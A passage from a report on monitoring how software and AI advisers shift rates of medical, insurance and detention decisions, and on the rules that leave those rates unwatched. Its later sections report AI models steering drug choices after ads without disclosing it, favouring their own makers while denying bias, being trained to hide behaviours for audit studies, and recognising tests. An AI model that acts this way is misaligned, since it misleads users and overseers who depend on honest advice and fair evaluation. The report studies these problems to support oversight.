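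The old rate was not a public choice either. In the bail court it resulted from the combined habits of 62 judges, and no voter or legislator had approved it. Keeping it would also favour one balance of errors over another. Kentucky's legislature at least set its cut-off in a public law, which voters could object to.

Eliminating differences between judges would also remove the evidence needed to compare detention rates. Researchers could estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, but only because some judges released many more people than others. If a tool made every judge equally strict, the court would have to vary the cut-off deliberately to find out whether a different rate would be better.

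## What do present rules require anyone to monitor?

No major rule in force in the United States or the European Union in December 2026 requires anyone to measure intervention rates with and without an advisory tool. Most of the rules rely on a person to check each recommendation, and some exempt software from further oversight because of that check. Medicare's new collection of data on insurers' individual decisions comes closest, but it will not record whether software influenced them.

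### Software that the FDA leaves alone

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The agency interprets the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding. Exempt software must meet four conditions:

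- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
- It advises health professionals, not patients.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its advice, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about "an individual patient".

The FDA suggests that developers meet the last condition by explaining what the software is for, what data it uses, how it works and how it performed in studies. The list does not include how often the software recommends a treatment, or how that compares with how often doctors already choose it. A doctor could understand the basis for every recommendation and still treat more borderline patients than before.

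The 2026 revision of FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software loosened the rules for software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. FDA will no longer enforce its device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). One of FDA's examples is software that assigns each patient with chronic low back pain to either conservative treatment or a spine surgeon. Doctors may well disagree on that choice, although a strict reading of the "only one option" condition would exclude borderline cases. If referrals rose from 20% of these patients to 25%, surgeons would see a quarter more of them. The guidance does not call for the developer to check whether the referral rate has changed.

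FDA issued the revision on January 6, 2026, without asking for public comment, and replaced that version on January 29. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual to make changes of this size without asking for comment.

FDA still regulates software that reads scans. It also regulates software for urgent decisions, because a doctor in a hurry has no time to review the software's reasoning. Software that advises patients also counts as a device. Medical chatbots may not be covered, however, because a product is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk software.

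Even for regulated software, the rate can go unmeasured. Recalls rose 31% at seven American centres after the introduction of early mammography software that FDA had approved, and researchers discovered the rise only by comparing the centres' records. Few AI tools on FDA's register have any plan for surveillance after release.

FDA's examples of acceptable support for doctors include lists of treatment options, and Practice Fusion's pain menu was such a list. Prosecutors pursued the company under kickback law, which depends on who paid for the advice and why, not on how the advice affected prescribing.

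### A disclosure rule that is about to end

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies the records software that hospitals use to take part in some Medicare programs. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to show users 31 facts about the tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who built and paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how its developer will monitor it. People in the industry call this list a "model card".

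In October 2026 ONC published a rule, HTI-5, that abolishes the cards. The rule takes effect on December 28, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's watchdog, so the old duty applies for a few more weeks. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that ONC removed only 14 but still abolished the cards. The rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools, which included watching for changes in a model's performance.

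ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for FDA and a federal anti-discrimination rule. The FDA argument is weak for the many tools that FDA exempts. Most commenters opposed the proposal, and some replied that the cards were for the hospital committees that buy software and check its safety.

Abolishing the cards affects the monitoring of rates less than this dispute suggests, because none of the 31 facts was the rate of intervention with and without the tool. The cards were still useful to anyone who wanted to measure that rate, because they had to describe a tool's output and intended use (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024), which would help a hospital decide which cases to count. From December 28, a hospital that wants these details may have to ask for them in its contract.

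### Medicare's denial figures

A 2024 federal regulation requires many insurers, including those in Medicare Advantage, to publish figures on prior authorization every year. They published the first set, covering 2025, in early 2026. KFF found that the largest insurers had denied 12% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, 14% in privately managed Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 18% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance.

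These figures are very coarse, because an insurer has to publish only one denial rate for standard requests and one for urgent requests, each covering every service except prescription drugs. Wellpoint, for example, reports that it denied 7.0% of standard requests under one of its Medicare contracts in 2025. A reader can't tell whether it denied 7% of requests for every service, or 2% of those for scans and 60% of those for rehabilitation stays. UnitedHealthcare's overall denial rate barely changed between 2019 and 2022, while its rate for post-acute care more than doubled.

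Insurers also don't have to say how many requests they received. The regulation does not specify which denominator to use when calculating rates. CMS acknowledges this in its *Prior Authorization Metrics Reporting Overview Template*, which insurers don't have to use. Most private employers' plans that pay claims from the employer's own funds publish none of these figures, although such plans cover most workers insured through their jobs.

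An insurer's published denial rate can rise when the insurer becomes more lenient. Some insurers waive review for doctors whose requests they nearly always approve. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests and denies 100, or 10%. It then waives review for a group of doctors who had made 400 of those requests and received 10 of the denials. The insurer now denies 90 of the remaining 600 requests, so its published rate rises to 15% even though it denies fewer requests.

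CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, is preparing to collect much more detailed data. It told commenters that it had "no data on key elements of service delivery", including denials of particular services. Each quarter, Medicare Advantage insurers will have to report the service, diagnosis and outcome for every decision, and the reason for any denial. In *Service Level Data Collection for Initial Determinations and Appeals*, Mulcahy (2025) invited insurers to join a voluntary pilot, with the first data due in late 2026, and expected to extend the collection to all plans in 2027.

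With these data, CMS could compare denial rates for similar patients and services across insurers and over time. It could easily see a rise like UnitedHealthcare's within a few quarters, but finding the cause would be harder. Several commenters asked CMS to record whether an insurer had used AI in a decision, and CMS said it would consider further items in future updates. On the draft form, insurers report only whether an outside vendor took part in any capacity. Their answers would not show whether AI was used, because an insurer may have built its own model and a vendor may not use AI.

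### State laws that reserve denials for clinicians

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the treating doctor's recommendation. A similar Texas law bars automated systems from making a denial, even in part.

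California also requires insurers to review their software's performance, use and outcomes periodically, with the aim of making it accurate and reliable. State regulators can inspect the software. An insurer could use these reviews to compare denial rates with and without the software, but the law doesn't require that. An insurer could comply by checking whether the software's individual recommendations were correct.

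### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. These include tools for emergency triage and decisions about public benefits, as well as some tools used in policing, immigration and the courts. AI in a medical device also qualifies if the device needs an outside safety assessment.

Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These overseers must also be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Hospitals, agencies and other users must monitor the system according to the developer's instructions, keep its logs for at least six months, and appoint trained overseers with the authority to intervene. These users must also report any serious incident they discover, such as a death.

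Developers also have to carry out post-market monitoring by collecting and analysing data on how a system performs throughout its life. This is the most promising of the Act's duties for detecting a shift. A developer could instruct every hospital to count its interventions before and after installation, and the hospitals would have to comply. But the monitoring is meant to show whether the system still complies with the Act, which has no requirement about the rate of intervention. A system can keep its stated accuracy while doctors who use it treat 33% of patients instead of 30%. The size of such a rise would not by itself make it a serious incident.

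None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as triage and benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose chatbot is not automatically high-risk, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic" risks, including harm to public health that could spread widely. A harmful shift in medical decisions might fit that definition, but the code of practice that developers can use to show compliance concentrates on four other risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation.

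### Why human review leaves the rate unwatched

All these rules depend to some extent on a human in the loop, a person who checks the software's output before it takes effect. That person sees one case at a time and decides whether the advice is acceptable. In a borderline case, a recommendation for or against acting is usually acceptable.

A hypothetical insurer in California has 50 reviewing doctors, who each decide 40 borderline requests a month and refuse half. The insurer gives them software that points out possible reasons for refusal, and each doctor now refuses 23 a month on average. A doctor's monthly count typically varies by about three by chance, so none of them is likely to notice the change. Together they refuse 150 more requests a month, while the insurer's total typically varies by only about 22 by chance. The insurer could detect the increase within weeks, but California's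 law doesn't require it to look. The insurer has complied with the rule on who may deny care, because a qualified doctor considered the patient's record before each refusal.

Training reviewers to resist automation bias would help with only part of the problem. Kentucky's judges changed how often they required money bail when an official recommendation was added to risk levels that many of them already knew. They may not have been trusting a machine too much.

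Human review can also become a reason not to monitor. The FDA exempts some software partly because a doctor can check the basis for its recommendations. ICE defended its New York office by pointing to officers' discretion in each case, a defence that only the office's overall detention rate rebutted.

Defenders of the present rules can reply that human review stops gross errors, and the evidence supports them. Radiologists in Scotland rejected 96% of the software's flags on examinations they had already cleared, and clinicians in Texas seem to have reversed more than half of the refusals in Medicare's WISeR pilot. Monitoring rates could not replace human review, because the rate would not change if software wrongly refused 500 people and wrongly approved 500 others.

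Reporting also costs money. HTI-5 will save an estimated $108 million a year, according to Pennic, though that figure covers the whole rule, not just the model cards. One commenter told CMS that its new data collection would be an "immense burden" on insurers. CMS refused a request to collect less detail because it would lose information about particular services.

Organisations can also game the figures. If the insurer that denied 100 of 1,000 requests started requiring approval for another 1,000 routine services and approved them all, its denial rate would fall from 10% to 5% without helping anyone. A hospital under pressure to keep its treatment rate steady might withhold treatment from people who need it.

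These are good reasons to require counts as well as percentages and to avoid treating every rise as misconduct, but weaker reasons not to measure, especially for insurers, which already have to record each request and decision. Massachusetts made private insurers submit detailed figures by type of service in 2025. KFF reports that the state then banned prior authorization for a range of services, including some that insurers had nearly always approved.

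| Rule | Who must act | What is measured | Would a shift in the rate show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision support | Developers of software that counts as a device | Safety and effectiveness; nothing for exempt software | No |
| US model cards (until December 28, 2026) | Developers of certified records software | How the tool was built and how well it performs | No |
| Medicare's published denial figures | Insurers | Yearly denial rates for all services together | Only if it affected a large share of requests |
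| Medicare Advantage decision data (pilot) | Insurers | Each decision, by service and diagnosis | Yes, but not whether software caused it |
| California's Senate Bill 1120 | Insurers | The software's performance, use and outcomes, in reviews the insurer designs | Only if the insurer or the state looked for it |
| EU AI Act (high-risk duties from December 2027) | Developers and users | Performance and serious incidents | Only if the developer chose to track it |

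## How could an AI adviser used by millions be overseen at the level of rates?

Overseers would have to count what the adviser recommends across all its users and compare how its versions advise randomly chosen users. The provider could do both with data it already has, but outsiders mostly can't. Even a reliable count would not show whether a change in the rate of a recommendation came from the model's training, a sponsor or an aim its makers never intended.

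Some AI advisers already have enough users for oversight of rates to matter. About 650,000 American doctors, two-thirds of the total, use a medical chatbot called OpenEvidence, according to company figures in Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). They consulted it during nearly 27 million patient encounters in April 2026. The service is free for doctors because drug and device companies buy ads on it. In December the company began letting American hospitals build the chatbot into their record systems for free (Hughes, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*, 2026).

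### A shift of 0.3 points

Suppose people consult an AI adviser in 10 million cases a year about whether to carry out a certain intervention, and they do so in 30% of them. OpenEvidence, at its April pace, would handle 10 million encounters in about 11 days. If a new version of the adviser raised the rate to 30.3%, there would be 30,000 more interventions a year, but a doctor with 1,000 such cases a year would carry out only three more.

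By the earlier formula, the number of cases needed on each side of the change is

*n* = 7.85 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.303 × 0.697) / 0.003² ≈ 367,000

A hospital with 3,600 cases a year would need about a century of data before the change and another century after it. The provider, with about 27,400 cases a day, would need two weeks before and two weeks after.

Having enough cases rules out chance as the explanation for a change in the overall rate, but not a change in case mix. If people intervene in 20% of mild cases and 40% of severe ones, a rise in the severe share from 50% to 51.5% raises the overall intervention rate by the same 0.3 points. A bad flu season or a new group of users could easily change the mix that much.

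The provider would need the hospitals' data to measure decisions as well as advice. Building the chatbot into hospital records could let the provider link the two, if the hospitals allowed it.

### Leans from training

The evidence is strongest for biases that come from training, such as many chatbots' tendency to recommend overly urgent care. Training can also lead models to favour particular products. Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, describes a study in which five leading models preferred familiar drug brands to alternatives with the same active ingredient. Their choices often differed from what doctors prescribe, and in a simulation they raised drug costs substantially. The favoured products tended to be prominent online, so the models may have learned these preferences from the results of past marketing, without anyone paying for a recommendation.

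### Sponsors

OpenAI shows ads to people on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans and picks them by the topic of the current conversation, according to *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026). By August 2026 it allowed some health ads and had changed its advertising rules four times since March (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*). In November a marketing business began offering ChatGPT ads to American health systems, according to *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026).

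These ads can change the advice itself only if the model sees them. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people react to ads in chatbot answers, cites OpenAI and Perplexity for an approach that leaves the answer unchanged and adds a matching ad separately. Such an ad could still influence the reader.

Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York placed a clearly labelled drug ad before each of 33 clinical cases and asked 12 models to choose a treatment. The models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of answers, compared with 35% without the ad, according to *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026). The choice often moved between drugs that were all appropriate, so a doctor who checked a single answer would have found nothing wrong. When the models explained their choice freely, only 29.9% of the answers mentioned the ad.

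The effect of the ads varied greatly between companies. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French article on the study, reports that it exceeded 20 points for all three of Google's Gemini models, while Anthropic's three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. Because the models had to choose one of four drugs in the main experiment, the results show that an ad can change which drug a model recommends, but not whether it makes the model recommend drugs more often.

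A company could also instruct its model to promote a sponsor's products. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to pick an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". The last column of the table shows the average share of the books people named as promoted that really were promoted. People who noticed no bias count as zero in that average.

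| How people chose a book | Picked a sponsored book | Identified promoted books correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

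Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a very large effect, while the order of the list had little. Hiding the persuasion reduced the chatbot's success by about a third, but people still picked sponsored books twice as often as they would have at random. A doctor choosing a treatment would probably be harder to sway than someone choosing a free book, because the stakes are higher.

All of this shows what sponsors could do. Wójcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz (2026), in *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, looked for evidence that health chatbots now in use favour their owners' or sponsors' products, and found no study establishing that they do. One comparison they cite found chatbot answers less commercially biased than ordinary internet search.

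### Aims that nobody intended

A model might also favour an outcome that its makers never meant it to favour. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, looked for such preferences by changing one irrelevant detail of a question. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was OpenAI. OpenAI's own models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight one against Google. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that it had affected the estimate. Many of the biases in the study were small, and some of the tasks were artificial.

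In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own maker's controversies more favourably than other companies'. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google did not. No single conversation would have revealed this pattern, and Finke and Casper can't say whether the companies intended it, caused it by accident or ended up with models that had developed an aim of their own.

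Neither study involved a decision to test, treat or detain anyone. They are evidence that models can have undisclosed leanings, but there is no comparable evidence that an unintended aim has changed a rate of intervention.

Researchers are also developing audits that search a model for hidden aims. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to admit it. An AI auditor questioned each model and gave up to ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger one might do better.

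Auditing rates is easier because the auditor doesn't have to guess the aim. If a model recommends surgery more often than it used to, a count will show the increase, whatever caused it. But a count will miss any decisions that nobody thought to include.

### When a model recognises a test

Any audit that uses invented cases depends on the model treating them like real ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal workings of six models and found that all six distinguished test prompts from prompts in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which British government researchers helped write, warns that a model may behave better or worse than usual when it detects a test.

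How much this matters in practice is unsettled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models whose output mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a model because the model seemed to have detected the evaluation. The safest course is to check test results against real use. If a model recommends a scan in 40% of test cases and 46% of closely matched real ones, the test is a poor guide to the real rate, whether or not the model detected it.

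### Counting recommendations in real use

An independent body could count the AI's recommendations in the provider's logs. If several providers took part, it could also compare their rates. This would catch gradual changes in how often the AI recommends each option, and biases that appear only in real conversations.

Counting a chatbot's recommendations would be harder than counting an insurer's denials, because a chatbot's log is free text. Another program would have to identify which conversations concerned an eligible case and what the chatbot advised. Suppose 70% of the chatbot's answers recommend no intervention, and the program wrongly counts 1% of those as recommendations to intervene. If a new version of the chatbot words its answers differently and the error rate rises to 1.5%, the measured rate of recommendations will rise by 0.35 percentage points (0.70 × 0.5) although the advice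 is the same. That is more than the shift the oversight body is looking for, so people would have to check samples by hand after every update.

Privacy is the most serious objection, since people tell chatbots things they would not tell their families, though the oversight body would not need to hold the conversations. In Sentinel, the network the FDA uses to monitor drug safety, insurers and health systems keep their patients' records, run the agency's queries on them and mostly send back summary results. An AI provider could likewise return weekly counts for each version of its model, leaving out groups so small that the counts might identify someone. Inspectors would still have to read some conversations to verify the counts, and removing names from free text does not always hide who wrote it.

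Trade secrets are a weaker objection. Weekly counts reveal how many people use a product for a given purpose, which competitors would like to know, but they don't reveal how the model works. The body could keep the number of users confidential and publish only the rates.

### Staged updates and holdouts

Providers could release each new version to a random half of their users before releasing it to the rest. Both halves would face the same flu season and the same news, so a difference between them would almost certainly come from the update. In the example, each version would handle about 13,700 cases a day, and detecting a 0.3-point shift would take about four weeks. It would take somewhat longer in practice, because a single doctor's cases resemble one another.

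If the new version is better, half of the users go without it for a month, and an urgent safety fix could not wait that long. Small changes can also accumulate unnoticed. Ten updates that each add 0.1 points would raise the rate by a full point, but detecting any one of them would take about eight months. Keeping one old version in use for a small share of people would reveal the accumulated change, though those people would get outdated advice.

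A standing holdout, in which a small share of cases always get no advice, would measure the effect of having the adviser at all, which staged updates can't do. It suits a hospital that shows advice inside its own records. A public chatbot that withheld advice in 5% of 10 million cases a year would turn people away 500,000 times, and many would ask a different chatbot, so the provider would be comparing its own advice with a competitor's.

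### Fixed cases and published rates

Running the same cases on each new version of the model is the cheapest measure, and the only one here that can catch a shift before it affects anyone. The Mount Sinai researchers recommend running the cases with and without an ad, which would also reveal a sponsor's influence on the model. The main objections are that the model may detect that it is being tested and that a developer may tune it to the cases.

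Such a test can also miss anything outside the text of the answer. Wójcik and colleagues imagine two health chatbots that give identical advice to see a clinician, but one also adds a button that books an appointment at an affiliated clinic. The recommendation rate is the same, but the chatbot with the button will probably lead to more appointments, as defaults did in hospitals.

Companies could publish how often each version of their AI adviser recommends each option. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) shows that outsiders can produce similar figures. It collected 35,055 open-ended answers about mental health and recorded how often models recommended each intervention. In the typical group of questions about medication, the most common recommendation appeared in 60% of answers.

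Publishing how often an AI adviser makes each recommendation would let a hospital see when an update had changed the advice. It might also help people choose an adviser that gives the answer they want. A patient hoping for antibiotics could choose the chatbot that recommends them most often, and an insurer could choose the one that recommends expensive care least often.

### Declared targets

A provider could go further and declare the rate it aims for, at least on a published set of borderline cases. Someone would then have to choose openly how to balance missed interventions against needless ones, as Kentucky's legislature did. Later departures from the target would be easy to see.

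A model can meet a target rate while giving bad advice. GPT-4 recommended imaging at almost exactly the hospital's rate but disagreed with the hospital about a quarter of the patients. Corrections can also be crude. In *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026), a test of advice on over-the-counter medicines, adding a checklist to the prompt made all eight models more cautious. One of them, GPT-5.4-mini, then recognised 95.2% of the ambiguous questions, but its overall accuracy fell to 30.9%, below the 32.2% it would have scored by always answering yes.

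A single target would also be wrong for many places, because a clinic in Nairobi and a hospital in New York see different patients. An AI company probably should not choose the target itself. Medical societies already write guidelines on who needs a scan, and legislatures decide whom an agency may detain, so the company would do better to adopt their choices and disclose which ones it uses.

### Several models

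A hospital could consult models from several companies and look for disagreements. This might reveal a sponsor's influence, since the drug ads affected some companies' models much more than others'. But it would miss a bias that the models share, such as the preference for familiar brands. The hospital would also have to pay for every model and decide which one to believe when they differ.

### Disclosure of payments

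Disclosure is easy, but it addresses only sponsors' influence. Labels aimed at users seem to achieve little. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the warning and labels changed people's choices so little that the difference could be due to chance. Users can sometimes protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short prompt defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models, but people who don't suspect a sponsor have no reason to use it.

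Disclosing payments to an overseer is more promising, because the overseer would then know which rates to check and from what date. American drug companies already have to report payments to doctors and teaching hospitals in a public database. Extending that duty to payments for AI advice would be a modest step. Outside researchers have also begun to study who sees ads on ChatGPT, as in Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa's *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026).

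A dishonest sponsor could still disguise the purpose of a payment, as Purdue and Practice Fusion did in their contract.

### Who would run it?

Aviation offers one model. American pilots can report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes their names before passing the reports on. NASA does not enforce aviation rules, so pilots have less to fear from it than from the regulator. But this kind of system depends on someone noticing that something went wrong, and people don't report defensible decisions. Reports of drug side effects have a similar weakness, because they don't show how many people took the drug without trouble.

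The other model is closer to what overseeing rates requires. US airlines pool data from routine flights in a program that the non-profit MITRE runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. Analysts can look for patterns across many airlines even if every flight landed safely.

Airlines take part voluntarily, and they all lose if passengers stop trusting air travel. An AI company that earns money from a shift in rates, as Practice Fusion did, would have much less reason to cooperate. A body overseeing AI advice would therefore need a legal right to the counts. It should also be independent of any agency that uses the adviser, since ICE released its detention data only after a lawsuit. AI companies could pay for it through a fixed fee, as long as they had no say in what it examined.

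### The sceptic's case

A sceptic could reply that such a body would spend most of its time on false alarms. If it tracked 200 kinds of decision in ten groups of patients, it would have 2,000 rates to watch. At the usual 5% significance level, about 100 of them would appear to shift every month by chance.

A large provider can manage this problem. If the body accepted a false-alarm risk of only 1 in 10,000 for each rate, it could expect about one false alarm every five months. Detecting the 0.3-point shift would then take about 1.05 million cases on each side, or five to six weeks of traffic instead of two.

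A stricter threshold does not prevent alarms from real changes with harmless causes, such as new guidelines, cheaper tests or different users. The sceptic is right that simply monitoring the rate over time would raise many alarms that nobody could explain. Staged updates avoid most of this problem because the old and new versions are compared under the same conditions.

The sceptic also argues that nobody ever watched human advisers this closely. Textbooks, drug salespeople and senior colleagues have always influenced how often doctors intervene, and individual doctors differ by far more than 0.3 points. It may seem odd to worry about a chatbot's small lean while tolerating the 24-point gap in the veterans' hospitals between doctors who admitted few chest-pain patients and those who admitted many.

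Unlike the habits of individual doctors, which partly cancel out, a shared model's lean shifts the overall rate. A guideline can also change practice across a whole country, but anyone can read it and see when it changes. An AI provider can change its model overnight without announcing how the change affects the advice. The record of human advisers is not entirely reassuring either. Drug companies have long paid salespeople to visit doctors because the visits influence prescribing.

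The sceptic's strongest argument is about the burden of oversight. If the action is a cheap blood test, 30,000 more a year may not justify any of these measures beyond a set of fixed cases. If it is surgery or detention, a software update would lead to 30,000 more people a year having an operation or losing their liberty, and delaying the update by a month to compare the versions would be a small burden by comparison.
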